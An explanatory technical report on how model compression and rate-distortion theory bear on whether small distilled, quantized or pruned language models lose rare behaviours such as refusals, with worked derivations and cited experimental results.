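# How Much of a Large Model's Behaviour a Small Distilled Copy Can Keep, and Whether Rare Safety Behaviours Go First

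## What a small copy is, and where its bits are limited

Model compression replaces a trained AI model with a smaller copy that takes less memory and computation to run but rarely behaves exactly like the original. This report concerns large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). What a network has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers compress these models to fit them onto laptops and phones, or to serve more users from the same chips, and they have three main methods. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Quantization keeps the network's structure but stores each weight in fewer bits. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers.

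A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Real files are slightly larger. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, and got 4-bit files of 4.7 to 5.1 gigabytes from an original of 16.1. Part of the excess comes from the scales that the format stores alongside the weights. A 16-bit scale shared by a block of 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. The copy is still about 11 gigabytes smaller than the original, and the question is what the original can do that the copy cannot.

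Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits lowers its scores on the usual benchmarks very little. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, to a 4-bit format. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points, and nearly all of that came from a single test of commonsense reasoning. But the most likely next token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. Average accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same while many individual predictions change, and it doesn't show which ones.

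### Three ways to make a copy

Distillation got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, because the small ones carry information too: one handwritten 2 may get a tiny probability of being a 3, another of being a 7, and those numbers show how the teacher generalises. Language models follow the same recipe token by token. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of a response and over many prompts. As Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write it, the "forward" version is

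$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)=\sum_{v}\pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)},$$

where $\pi_T(v)$ and $\pi_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. With logarithms to base 2, the sum counts the extra bits it takes to encode the teacher's tokens with a code built for the student's probabilities. Forward KL heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to something the teacher does fairly often. Reverse KL swaps the two models, and a student can then drop some of the teacher's alternatives cheaply, provided the teacher gives high probability to whatever remains. The choice matters in practice. In experiments with 1-billion-weight students, Piskorz and colleagues got 71–73% accuracy with forward KL under every setting they tried, and anything from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. When an engineer has only the teacher's text and no probabilities,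 the student trains on log loss instead, which penalises it for giving low probability to the tokens that the teacher wrote.

Quantization is at bottom rounding. A 4-bit code has 16 levels, and each bit taken away roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding error, by the standard approximation that Kurt gives. Most methods do better than plain rounding by running some sample text, the calibration data, through the model and choosing the codes so that each layer's output changes little. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, state the objective as minimising

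$$\frac{1}{n}\,\|\widehat{W}X-WX\|_F^2,$$

where $W$ holds a layer's original weights, $\widehat{W}$ the quantized ones, and $X$ the inputs that reach the layer on $n$ tokens of calibration text. The formula has a blind spot. If one input channel stays near zero throughout the calibration text, badly rounded weights on that channel add almost nothing to the loss, and the damage shows only when some other kind of text activates the channel. Zhao and colleagues made 560 changes to a 3-bit model, each of which lowered this loss. On held-out text from the same source, 413 of them made the model's predictions worse.

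Pruning ranks the parts of a network by importance and removes the lowest. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a part's importance score as how much the network will degrade without it. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, estimate this score from calibration examples. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, take the absolute value, and add up the results over an attention head or a channel. A round of distillation then repairs some of the harm. As they pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its ability to follow instructions collapsed first. Its score on a standard instruction test had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41 at 30% removal, whereas it still kept more than half its accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning at 50%. Following instructions is about the most common thing a chat model does, so how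 often an ability is used cannot by itself determine the order in which abilities are lost. The calibration text may have contributed, since the study's general-purpose pruning set was BookCorpus, a collection of books in which nobody gives a model instructions.

All of these objectives are averages over text that an engineer picked. They compare different things (output probabilities, layer outputs, estimated changes in loss), but none of them gives direct weight to inputs missing from that text.

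### Two bit budgets

A bit budget is the number of bits allowed for describing the copy. The obvious one is the size of the stored file. A four-gigabyte file has 32 billion bits, so it can record at most that much about the original. The trained weights may hold less than this, and we have to measure how many bits each one holds.

Distillation has another limit, which is often far tighter. The student has no access to the teacher's weights and learns only from the transfer set, which consists of prompts and the teacher's outputs. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) defines this set as all the information to which a student has access. For plain text, a model's total log loss on its first pass through a dataset gives a rough estimate, because it is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise that dataset. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA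 Without Regret*, a 2025 study of low-cost fine-tuning, this loss is usually about 1 bit per token. On that estimate, 100 million tokens of teacher-written text carry about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. A 1-billion-weight student at 16 bits per weight takes up 2 gigabytes, 160 times as much, so in this example the transfer set is a tighter limit than the size of the student.

A teacher model's full probabilities hold much more information than text, though most of the data is redundant. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing them for a trillion tokens, with Llama 3's vocabulary, would take 128 petabytes. The paper tests two ways of storing far less, both of which keep about the same amount of data. A student trained on the 12 most probable tokens at each position ended at a loss of 2.87, worse than the 2.81 of a student with no teacher.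 When about 12 tokens were instead drawn at random in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, the loss was 2.75, the same as with the full distribution. In this comparison, which information was stored mattered more than how much. Keeping only the top tokens inflates their probabilities and leaves out the many rare tokens that together still matter, while random draws sometimes include them.

This limit does not apply to quantization and pruning, because they start from the original model's weights. Their calibration data affects where errors occur, but it does not limit what the copy can retain.

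No amount of training gets around the limit of the transfer set. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, model distillation as a chain in which the teacher labels a dataset and the student learns from the labelled dataset. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds: processing a message cannot add information about its source. In symbols,

$$I(T;S)\le I(T;D),$$

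where $T$ is the teacher, $D$ the transfer set, $S$ the student, and $I$ the mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A painter who works from a written description of a picture is in the same position. If the description leaves out the colour of the sky, no care with the brush will recover it. A larger student or a longer training run may extract more of what $D$ contains, but neither can extract more than that.

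A student may still match its teacher on behaviour that the transfer set doesn't show, because it has usually read much of the same web text already. If $S_0$ is the student before distillation, the inequality becomes $I(T;S\mid S_0)\le I(T;D\mid S_0)$, so the transfer set has to supply only what $S_0$ lacks. If the student can already do something, a few examples may be enough to draw it out.

Reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, shows most clearly how few bits training can involve. Thinking Machines applied the same inequality to it and counted about one bit per attempt. Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each come to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, and training a small add-on of 3 million weights on that signal worked as well as retraining the whole model. Forty kilobytes cannot hold a course in mathematics, so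 most of the skill must have been in the model already. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, defines "excess description length", which counts the bits of predictive information a model absorbs in training and helps separate new learning from better expression of old knowledge. If a small copy lacks a behaviour, this distinction determines whether restoring it takes many bits or hardly any.

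### What "rare" can mean

Here, a behaviour is what a model does on one kind of input. Examples are naming the capital of France and refusing a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. If the inputs for behaviour $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of all inputs, and the copy's response to them differs from the original's by a distortion $d_i$, the average distortion is $\sum_i p_i d_i$. A copy can get a behaviour with a tiny $p_i$ completely wrong and barely change the sum. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy copies, makes this precise.

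The shares depend on whose inputs one counts, however, and "rare" has at least three meanings that easily run together.

A behaviour can be seldom triggered in use. That is a fact about users, and it governs how long a loss might go unnoticed.

A behaviour can also be scarce in the transfer set, or in the calibration data when the copy is quantized or pruned. How scarce it is depends on the engineer's choice of prompts and on the teacher. *Respecting Transfer Gap in Knowledge Distillation* (2022), a study of classifiers, reports that a teacher's predictions are unbalanced even when its training data had equal numbers of every class, and that students do worse on the classes the teacher seldom predicts. But a student can still learn a class that is missing from the transfer set. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from a transfer set and then tested the student on all ten digits.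 It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes, mostly because the bias that sets how readily the network answers "3" was too low. After they raised the bias, the student misread only 14. The student had no earlier training, so it had learned about threes from the teacher's probabilities on the other digits.

Finally, the original may hold a behaviour so weakly that a slight disturbance changes the response. How weakly depends on the decision margin, which is how much higher the model scores its chosen answer than the next best. A common behaviour can have a narrower margin than a rare one. Chen and colleagues found that quantization best preserves the scores of the tokens a model ranks highest, which protects confident choices, but two nearly tied tokens can still switch order.

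How rare refusals are depends on which data one looks at. They are probably rare in ordinary use, since most people ask for help with emails and code, although reliable public figures are hard to find. They are common by design in safety training, where developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, and an original trained on many of them may favour refusal by a wide margin. They may not appear at all in the text used to calibrate a quantizer. Zhao and colleagues, for example, calibrated on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Calling refusal rare therefore doesn't help predict whether a copy will keep it unless one also knows which data the copying process used and how wide the original's margins were.

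The hypothesis is that a copy with too few bits loses rare behaviours before frequent ones, and that safety behaviours, especially refusal, are among the rare ones and so go early. The first part can be true and the second false if refusals are firmly learned or take few bits to describe. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) lists what students can lose while their headline scores hold, and it treats the long tail and the safety boundary as separate entries, each with its own literature. The safety entry covers shifts in either direction, since a student may become too willing to help with harm or may start declining harmless requests (over-refusal). A shortage of bits alone does not obviously predict over-refusal.

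A clear drop in refusals would not by itself show the cause. If the copy has too few bits to hold the behaviour, adding bits should restore it. If refusals disappear because the copying objective didn't reward keeping them, a larger copy made the same way could lose them too, and a few well-chosen examples might restore them without making the copy larger.

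## Theory: which behaviours a limited budget keeps

A small copy's limited number of bits can explain why it lost a refusal only if the best possible copy of that size would lose it too. Rate-distortion theory describes that best copy. Claude Shannon set out the theory in 1959 for messages that may arrive with slight errors, and the same mathematics applies to a copy whose behaviour may differ slightly from the original model's. Whether the best copy loses rare behaviours depends on how one measures that difference.

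### The fewest bits for a given error

Take a random original $X$, a copy $\hat X$, and a distortion $d(X,\hat X)$ that puts a number on the difference between them. The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ is the smallest number of bits that can keep the average distortion at $D$ or below. Shannon's result, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, state it, is

$$R(D)=\min\big\{\,I(X;\hat X)\ :\ \text{the average of }d(X,\hat X)\text{ is at most }D\,\big\}.$$

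The minimum is taken over all methods, including random ones, of turning originals into copies within the distortion limit. The method that achieves it is the one whose copies reveal the least about their originals. Shannon proved that, for long enough sequences of independent originals, some code can meet the limit using arbitrarily close to $R(D)$ bits per original, and that no code can meet it with fewer than $R(D)$.

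For a number drawn from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, with distortion measured as squared error, the formula gives $R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$. Once $D$ reaches $\sigma^2$, no bits are needed, because one can always guess the mean. Solving for the distortion at a budget of $r$ bits gives $D=\sigma^2 2^{-2r}$, so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter, as it does when rounding weights.

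An engineer compresses one model, not a long sequence of them. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the trained weights as a random draw, since different training data or another training run would have produced different weights. The lower limit then still holds on average over the models that training might have produced. Shannon's result that a code can reach this limit is less certain to apply to a single model, though a layer with millions of similar weights is itself a long sequence.

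### Dividing the budget

Suppose a model has behaviours 1 to $N$, with shares $p_i$ of all inputs as before, and the copy spends $r_i$ bits on behaviour $i$. If $D_i(r_i)$ is the least distortion possible with that many bits, the best copy with a total budget of $R$ bits solves

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_N\ge 0}\ \sum_i p_i\,D_i(r_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i r_i\le R.$$

Suppose for now that the behaviours are unrelated, so that knowing one doesn't help with another. A behaviour's frequency then affects how much an error counts, but not how many bits the behaviour takes. In ordinary text compression, frequency does affect length. Morse code, for example, can give Q a long signal because operators seldom send it. A copy, however, has to store the full description of a rare behaviour all the time, which takes as much room as a frequent behaviour of the same complexity.

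At the best division, moving a small part of the budget from one behaviour to another brings no gain. So every behaviour that receives bits has the same value of $p_i\,|D_i'(r_i)|$, its frequency times the drop in distortion per extra bit. Call this common value $\lambda$. A behaviour receives no bits if its value is below $\lambda$ even at $r_i = 0$. Whether a rare behaviour receives any bits therefore depends on how steeply its distortion falls at the start, which differs between the usual distortion measures. The worked examples below are derivations that apply standard formulas to invented frequencies, not experimental results.

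Log loss suits a copy that answers with probabilities. If the copy gave probability $q$ to what the original in fact did, its loss is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A copy that stores nothing about a behaviour can only spread its probability over everything the original might have done, and its average loss is then the entropy $H_i$, the number of bits needed to pin the behaviour down. No and Weissman (2017), in *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*, show that the rate-distortion function is a straight line, $R(D)=H-D$, and that a very plain scheme reaches it: store part of the material exactly and guess the rest from the overall odds. For our behaviours this means

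$$D_i(r_i)=H_i-r_i,\qquad \sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_i p_iH_i-\sum_i p_ir_i.$$

Every bit used to store behaviour $i$ reduces the loss by the same amount, $p_i$. The best plan is to store the most frequent behaviour completely, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. The complexity $H_i$ doesn't affect the order.

Take 1,000 behaviours of 100 bits each, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, so that the second is half as common as the first and the last a thousandth as common. A complete copy takes 100,000 bits. With 50,000 bits the best copy holds ranks 1 to 500 exactly and nothing whatever of ranks 501 to 1,000. The stored half accounts for

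$$\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{500}}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{1000}}=\frac{6.793}{7.485}=90.7\%$$

of the information, weighted by use. If frequencies fall off faster, as 1/rank², the same copy keeps 99.94% and has still lost the same 500 behaviours. A lost behaviour doesn't leave a blank, though. The copy falls back on the overall odds, so it will do something, and probably something that would have been normal elsewhere.

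Squared error leads to a more gradual division with an equally hard edge. If the original's response on behaviour $i$ is a Gaussian quantity with variance $s_i^2$, then $D_i(r_i)=s_i^2\,2^{-2r_i}$. Equal slopes now require $p_is_i^2\,2^{-2r_i}$ to have the same value $t$ for every behaviour that gets any bits, and solving for $r_i$ gives

$$r_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{p_i s_i^2}{t}\right).$$

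Information theorists call this reverse water-filling, with $t$ as the water level. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, derive the same formula for a language model's weights and note that components below the water level get no bits and end up at zero.

Let four behaviours have unit variance and frequencies 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. The most frequent one takes the first half bit of the budget alone. Then the second joins it, and at 2.1 bits the third. After that comes a long wait. The rarest behaviour gets its first bits only when $t$ has fallen to 0.001, and by then the other three hold

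$$\tfrac12\left(\log_2 600+\log_2 300+\log_2 99\right)\approx 12.0\ \text{bits}.$$

At that point the total distortion is 0.004, compared with 1 for a copy that stores nothing. Average distortion has fallen by 99.6%, but the rarest behaviour is still entirely missing. Past the threshold, the copy improves quickly because all four behaviours share each further bit equally.

The order in which behaviours enter depends on $p_is_i^2$, not on $p_i$ alone. The variance $s_i^2$ measures how far the original's response can lie from the best default guess, so a rare behaviour that departs strongly from the default can enter before a more common one that hardly does. If the fourth behaviour had a variance of 99, it would enter together with the third. As the budget grows, no behaviour loses bits it already has. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) uses this property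 to nest copies of several sizes inside one another. Each larger budget lowers the water level, and the nested copies need no more bits than separately designed ones.

Right-or-wrong loss counts each response as either the same as the original's or different. Let the original choose one of $q$ equally likely responses. A copy with no bits is right with probability $1/q$, and Xu, Huang and You (2026), in *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions*, list the classical formula for doing better:

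$$R(D)=\log_2 q-h(D)-D\log_2(q-1),\qquad 0\le D\le 1-\tfrac1q,$$

where $D$ is the error rate and $h(D)=-D\log_2D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. At $D=1-1/q$, pure chance, this curve is flat. A tiny step away from chance costs almost nothing, so distortion falls infinitely steeply with the first bits, and however rare a behaviour is, its first sliver is worth buying.

A copy with limited capacity can do better by storing partial information about many answers than by storing a few exactly. Suppose it has one bit for three yes-or-no answers, which would take three bits to store in full. If it stores one answer and guesses the other two, it will be right two times in three on average. Storing the majority answer and giving it all three times raises that to 75%. Codes that encode more answers together reach about 83% with the same third of a bit per answer.

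The equal-slope condition can be solved here as well. With two possible responses per behaviour, the accuracy on behaviour $i$ comes out as

$$A_i=\frac{2^{p_i/\lambda}}{1+2^{p_i/\lambda}}.$$

For the same four frequencies and $\lambda=0.1$, the copy uses about 1.46 of the 4 bits that full accuracy would take. It is right 98.5% of the time on the most frequent behaviour, 88.9% on the second, 66.5% on the third and 50.2% on the rarest. Every behaviour gets some of the budget, but the rarest gets only about nine millionths of a bit, which leaves the copy barely better than chance on it. Accuracy on the rarest behaviour reaches 90% only at a budget of about 3.5 bits, when the other three are nearly perfect.

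Spending a fraction of a bit on a behaviour makes sense only when a code handles many similar behaviours together. If the copying method stores each answer separately, accuracy rises in proportion to the bits spent, and the budget again goes to behaviours in strict order, as it does under log loss.

Xu and colleagues help explain why the same budget is divided so differently under different distortion measures. For any measure, they write the rate as $R(D)=H-E(D)$, where $E(D)$ is the greatest uncertainty about the original that a distortion of $D$ permits. Using $r$ bits optimally always leaves $H-r$ bits of uncertainty, but the measures differ in how much distortion they assign to it. Log loss falls by the same amount with every bit used, while right-or-wrong loss falls most with the first bits.

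The straight line $H-D$ and the strict queue both require a copy that can output any probability distribution. No and Weissman prove that one can rewrite any fixed-length compression problem as a log-loss problem with the same best codes, but the rewritten problem allows the copy only a limited set of distributions, determined by the original problem's distortion measure. So a compression problem need not end in a strict queue, even though it can be rewritten in this way.

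In practice, copying and testing use different measures of error. Distillation trains on log loss or KL divergence, most quantizers minimise a squared error, and a test of refusals usually marks each response as right or wrong. The measure used in copying determines how bits are divided among behaviours. The test only shows the result, so scoring a student more leniently doesn't restore rare behaviours it lost under strict log loss.

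### Shared rules and unequal stakes

The results so far depend heavily on the assumption that behaviours are unrelated. Suppose instead that, among the 1,000 behaviours under log loss, ranks 501 to 1,000 all follow from one rule of 100 bits. Each of them is rare, but together they make up 9.3% of use. A bit used for the rule lowers the loss on all 500 at once, so it saves 9.3%, compared with 13.4% for a bit used for rank 1 and 6.7% for rank 2. The rule would therefore be stored second, after rank 1. A copy with 200 bits would hold it, and 50,100 bits would be enough for all 1,000 behaviours.

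The rule need not be so short. At 1,000 bits, stored whole, it would save as much per bit as a single behaviour with a frequency of 0.93%, and would rank fifteenth. Its size also counts only the bits it adds to what the copy already stores. To apply a rule such as "decline if the request is harmful", the copy needs some grasp of what is harmful, and a model that can summarise crime reports or discuss medication may already have most of it. How many bits the refusal rule adds in real models would have to be measured.

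Relatedness can also hurt. If a rare behaviour is an exception to a common rule, a copy that keeps the rule and drops the exception will apply the rule where it shouldn't. For a chat model, answering helpfully is a common rule and refusal is an exception to it, so a copy that lost the exception would consistently answer requests it should refuse.

The other assumption, that an error matters only in proportion to how often it occurs, is a choice. If $w_i$ is the harm done by one unit of distortion on behaviour $i$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\sum_i w_ip_iD_i(r_i)$. The only change to the formulas above is that $w_ip_i$ replaces $p_i$, but this may completely change the order in which behaviours are kept.

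A small weight is often enough to keep a rare behaviour. In the log-loss example with a budget of 50,000 bits, the last behaviour kept is rank 500, which is twice as frequent as rank 1,000. Any weight above 2 therefore puts rank 1,000 ahead of rank 500, and swapping them lowers the usage-weighted score by about 0.013 percentage points. Rank 1,000 would need a weight of 1,000 to reach the front, but it doesn't have to be first to be kept.

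Squared error allows a general estimate of the price. Suppose $n$ behaviours receive bits and the copy reserves one bit for a rare behaviour that had none. Each of the $n$ gives up $1/n$ of a bit, assuming that each has that much to give, and so its distortion grows by the factor

$$2^{2/n}.$$

Reserving one bit for the rare behaviour cuts its distortion to a quarter, but raises the distortion of the active behaviours that give up the bit. If three behaviours share the loss, their distortion rises by a large factor, 1.59. If a thousand share it, the factor is 1.0014, and with a million the change is too small to measure. In general, reserving $k$ bits multiplies the distortion of $n$ active behaviours by $2^{2k/n}$, so the increase depends on the ratio of reserved bits to the behaviours that give them up.

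If refusal needs few bits, keeping it takes very little from a large model's many other behaviours. A copy that still loses refusal then does so because its objective gave refusal no special weight. Blaming the budget itself would require showing that refusal takes up a considerable share of it. This argument applies only to a few chosen behaviours, since reserving bits for all 500 unrelated behaviours in the lower half of the example would take 50,000 bits. Someone also has to know beforehand which rare behaviours matter and choose among them. Several methods reweight the copying objective to favour chosen behaviours.

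### From behaviours to weights

No quantizer gives bits to behaviours. It gives them to weights, and one weight may serve thousands of behaviours. Gao and colleagues connect the two by measuring distortion at the model's output. For a model $f$ with weights $w$ and compressed weights $\hat w$, they define

$$d(w,\hat w)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\|f_w(X)-f_{\hat w}(X)\|^2\big],$$

an average over inputs $X$, which is where frequency enters. For models that output probabilities they put KL divergence or a similar measure in place of the squared difference.

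They then prove a lower bound on the bits for a linear model, $f_w(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, with uncorrelated inputs of mean zero and Gaussian weights. If the weights are independent with variances $s_i^2$, and $\lambda_i$ is the mean square of input $i$, the bound amounts to

$$R(D)\ \ge\ \sum_i\max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i s_i^2}{\mu}\right),\qquad D=\sum_i\min(\mu,\ \lambda_is_i^2).$$

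This is the squared-error rule again, with the strength of an input replacing the frequency of a behaviour. They also show that, for linear models, a compressor exists that reaches the bound. It discards every weight whose $\lambda_is_i^2$ is below the level $\mu$. In their example, three weights have variances 3, 2 and 1, and the corresponding inputs have the same variances. As the permitted distortion rises from zero, the third weight drops out at $D=3$ and the second at $D=9$, when about 0.6 bits remain.

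If an input is active a share $p_i$ of the time, and has mean square $a_i^2$ when it is, then $\lambda_i=p_ia_i^2$. So $\lambda_i$ is proportional to how often the input is active and to the square of its strength. An input active on a thousandth of the text at ten times the usual strength has the same $\lambda_i$ as one active on a tenth of the text at the usual strength, so rarity in the data doesn't by itself put a weight below the water level.

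Real networks aren't linear, so Gao and colleagues use an approximation for them. They estimate each weight's importance from the squared gradient of the output, averaged over inputs, and prune the weights with the smallest importance times squared size. On small image classifiers, this gave a lower validation loss than pruning by weight size alone at every compression ratio they tried. The averaging carries the frequency bias over from the linear case, because a weight that affects the output only on rare inputs has a small average squared gradient unless its effect on those inputs is large.

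That bias comes from the choice of distortion measure, and Isik, Weissman and No (2022) use a different one in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*. They object that the Gaussian assumption lacks evidence and find that a Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, fits the weights of trained networks better. They measure distortion as the absolute error of the weights after scaling each layer, and prove that this error limits the change in output for the worst input of a given size. The measure doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. The best reconstruction still sets a share $(D/D_{\max})^2$ of the weights exactly to zero, where $D_{\max}$ is the distortion of a copy with no bits. That share is a quarter with a budget of one bit per weight and a sixteenth with two. So a good compressor prunes weights, mainly small ones, even when all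 inputs count equally. The guarantee for the worst input is probably loose in practice, because it multiplies the norms of all the layers together.

A distorted copy can also be better than its original. *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (Bu, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measures distortion as the rise in average loss on the training data, and proves that compression tightens a bound on the gap between a model's results on training data and on new data. This second effect can outweigh the rise in training loss, and in the paper's experiment with handwritten digits the compressed network did better on new data than the original. Refusals can also change for the better, as when a copy stops declining harmless requests that its original declined.

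Recent quantizers apply the water-filling formula to language models almost literally. Young (2025), in *Radio*, sets the number of bits for each group of weights to

$$B_n=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{2\ln 2\;G_n^2S_n^2}{V},\quad\text{limited to the range 0 to 8},$$

where $S_n^2$ is the variance of the weights in the group, $G_n^2$ measures how strongly the output responds to them, and $V$ is adjusted until the model meets its target size. The estimate of $G_n^2$ comes from 128 passages of C4, a collection of web text. At an average of 4 bits, the method reduced about 2% of the weights to zero in two of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 and 13 billion weights, and about 0.6% in a smaller one. The hard edge exists in practice, then, but at 4 bits very little lies beyond it.

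The losses at 3 bits were still uneven. For Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on five commonsense tests fell from 64.8% to 62.8%, while the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 14.1% to 7.8%. Worked mathematics is probably scarce in 128 passages of web text, which would fit the frequency account. But a mathematics problem takes many steps, and one wrong token can spoil the answer, so small errors spread evenly over the model could produce the same pattern.

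Ordentlich and Polyanskiy explain why the edge matters so little at higher rates. With enough bits the water level lies below every component, so each gets some. The best plan then still leaves larger errors on the weights whose inputs are weak, in inverse proportion to $\lambda_i$, but it gives up none of them. A quantizer that ignores the calibration data and treats all inputs alike needs

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i}$$

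more bits per weight for the same average error. For two inputs with $\lambda$ of 1 and 0.01 this comes to 1.17 bits. One can regard it as an insurance premium: in return, the weak input is copied as accurately as the strong one, which pays off if it later turns out to matter.

GPTQ, a widely used quantizer, gives every weight the same number of bits and uses calibration data only to compensate for rounding errors. Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026), in *WaterSIC*, prove that this can fall short of the theoretical limit by any amount. Their method, also called WaterSIC, varies the precision across the columns of each weight matrix, with finer steps for columns whose inputs vary more in ways that earlier inputs don't predict. For Gaussian weights at high rates, it comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit. The practical gap between the two methods seems small for Llama-3-8B, where Ordentlich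 and Polyanskiy estimate that GPTQ with a random rotation of the weights comes within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC, at least at high rates.

The division of bits matters much more at low rates. Lifar and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, where lower is better. Llama-3.2-1B scores 9.76 on WikiText-2 before compression, and their copies score 9.92 at 4 bits, 16.19 at 2 bits and 82.44 at 1 bit. Their 2-bit copy is degraded but usable, while a version of GPTQ that also compresses its output losslessly is close to useless at nearly the same budget, scoring 86.80 at 1.94 bits.

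WaterSIC also applies the sharp cut-off explicitly in one of its steps. Some inputs to a layer hardly vary over the calibration text, and Lifar and colleagues call these dead features. If an input's variance is below a thousandth of the median for its layer, the method sets its whole column of weights to zero and uses the bits elsewhere. Early layers can have a substantial number of such columns. An input that responds only to harmful requests would look dead if the calibration text contained none, and its column would be set to zero. But if the input were active at typical strength on just 1% of the calibration tokens, its variance would be about ten times the threshold, and the column would stay.

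## Theory: how much a model of a given size can hold

Limited capacity causes a copy to lose something only when there is more to learn than it can hold. The capacities in the examples so far were invented. To measure real ones, researchers train models on data whose information content they know exactly, adding more until the models stop absorbing it.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up biographies. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, so that anyone who knows the lists of options needs 47.6 bits to specify one person's details. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on sentences stating these facts. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, which is the usual word for weights in this literature. The log loss then gives the number of bits stored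 per parameter:

$$\frac{N(\log_2 N_0-\ell_{\text{name}})+N(\log_2 S_0-\ell_{\text{details}})}{P},$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ the number of possible sets of details (so $\log_2 S_0=47.6$), $P$ the number of parameters, and each $\ell$ the average loss in bits. The wording of the sentences doesn't count. A million people learned perfectly come to about 55 million bits.

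When models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

Reaching 2 bits per parameter takes a lot of repetition. With 100 exposures per fact, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. That fell by a further factor of twenty when seven-eighths of the training text described other people, most of whom appeared only once, and even 1,000 exposures left it slightly below 1 bit. Filler that repeated facts about the same thousand people did no harm. The models that stored twenty times less had plenty of unused room. A student can therefore miss a rare fact because the fact appeared too rarely in its training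 text, and a larger student trained on the same text might miss it too.

Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge, so a lack of space cannot explain this loss. The more likely cause is the rounding method, an early implementation of GPTQ. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

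Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits per string. They measured memorisation by how far below 704 bits the trained model could encode each string. As they added strings, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This measure counts every token, whereas a model trained on biographies also has to learn English wording that isn't counted, which may explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.6. Both figures measure what training achieved, so better training could raise them.

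Morris and colleagues also found that training at 32 bits per weight instead of 16, which doubles the file size, raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, once the models were full, they memorised less of each passage as the training set grew and learned more of the general patterns that passages share.

A study from October 2026 seems at first to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts without a single error. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, represents each token as a list of numbers, and its width is the length of that list. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". Over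 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the minimum width followed

$$d_{\min}=2.756\,\ln(N+80.6)-10.09.$$

The number of facts grew more than a thousandfold while the width increased from about 3 to about 20. A power law fitted the smaller datasets equally well, and only datasets with more than 6,240 facts ruled it out.

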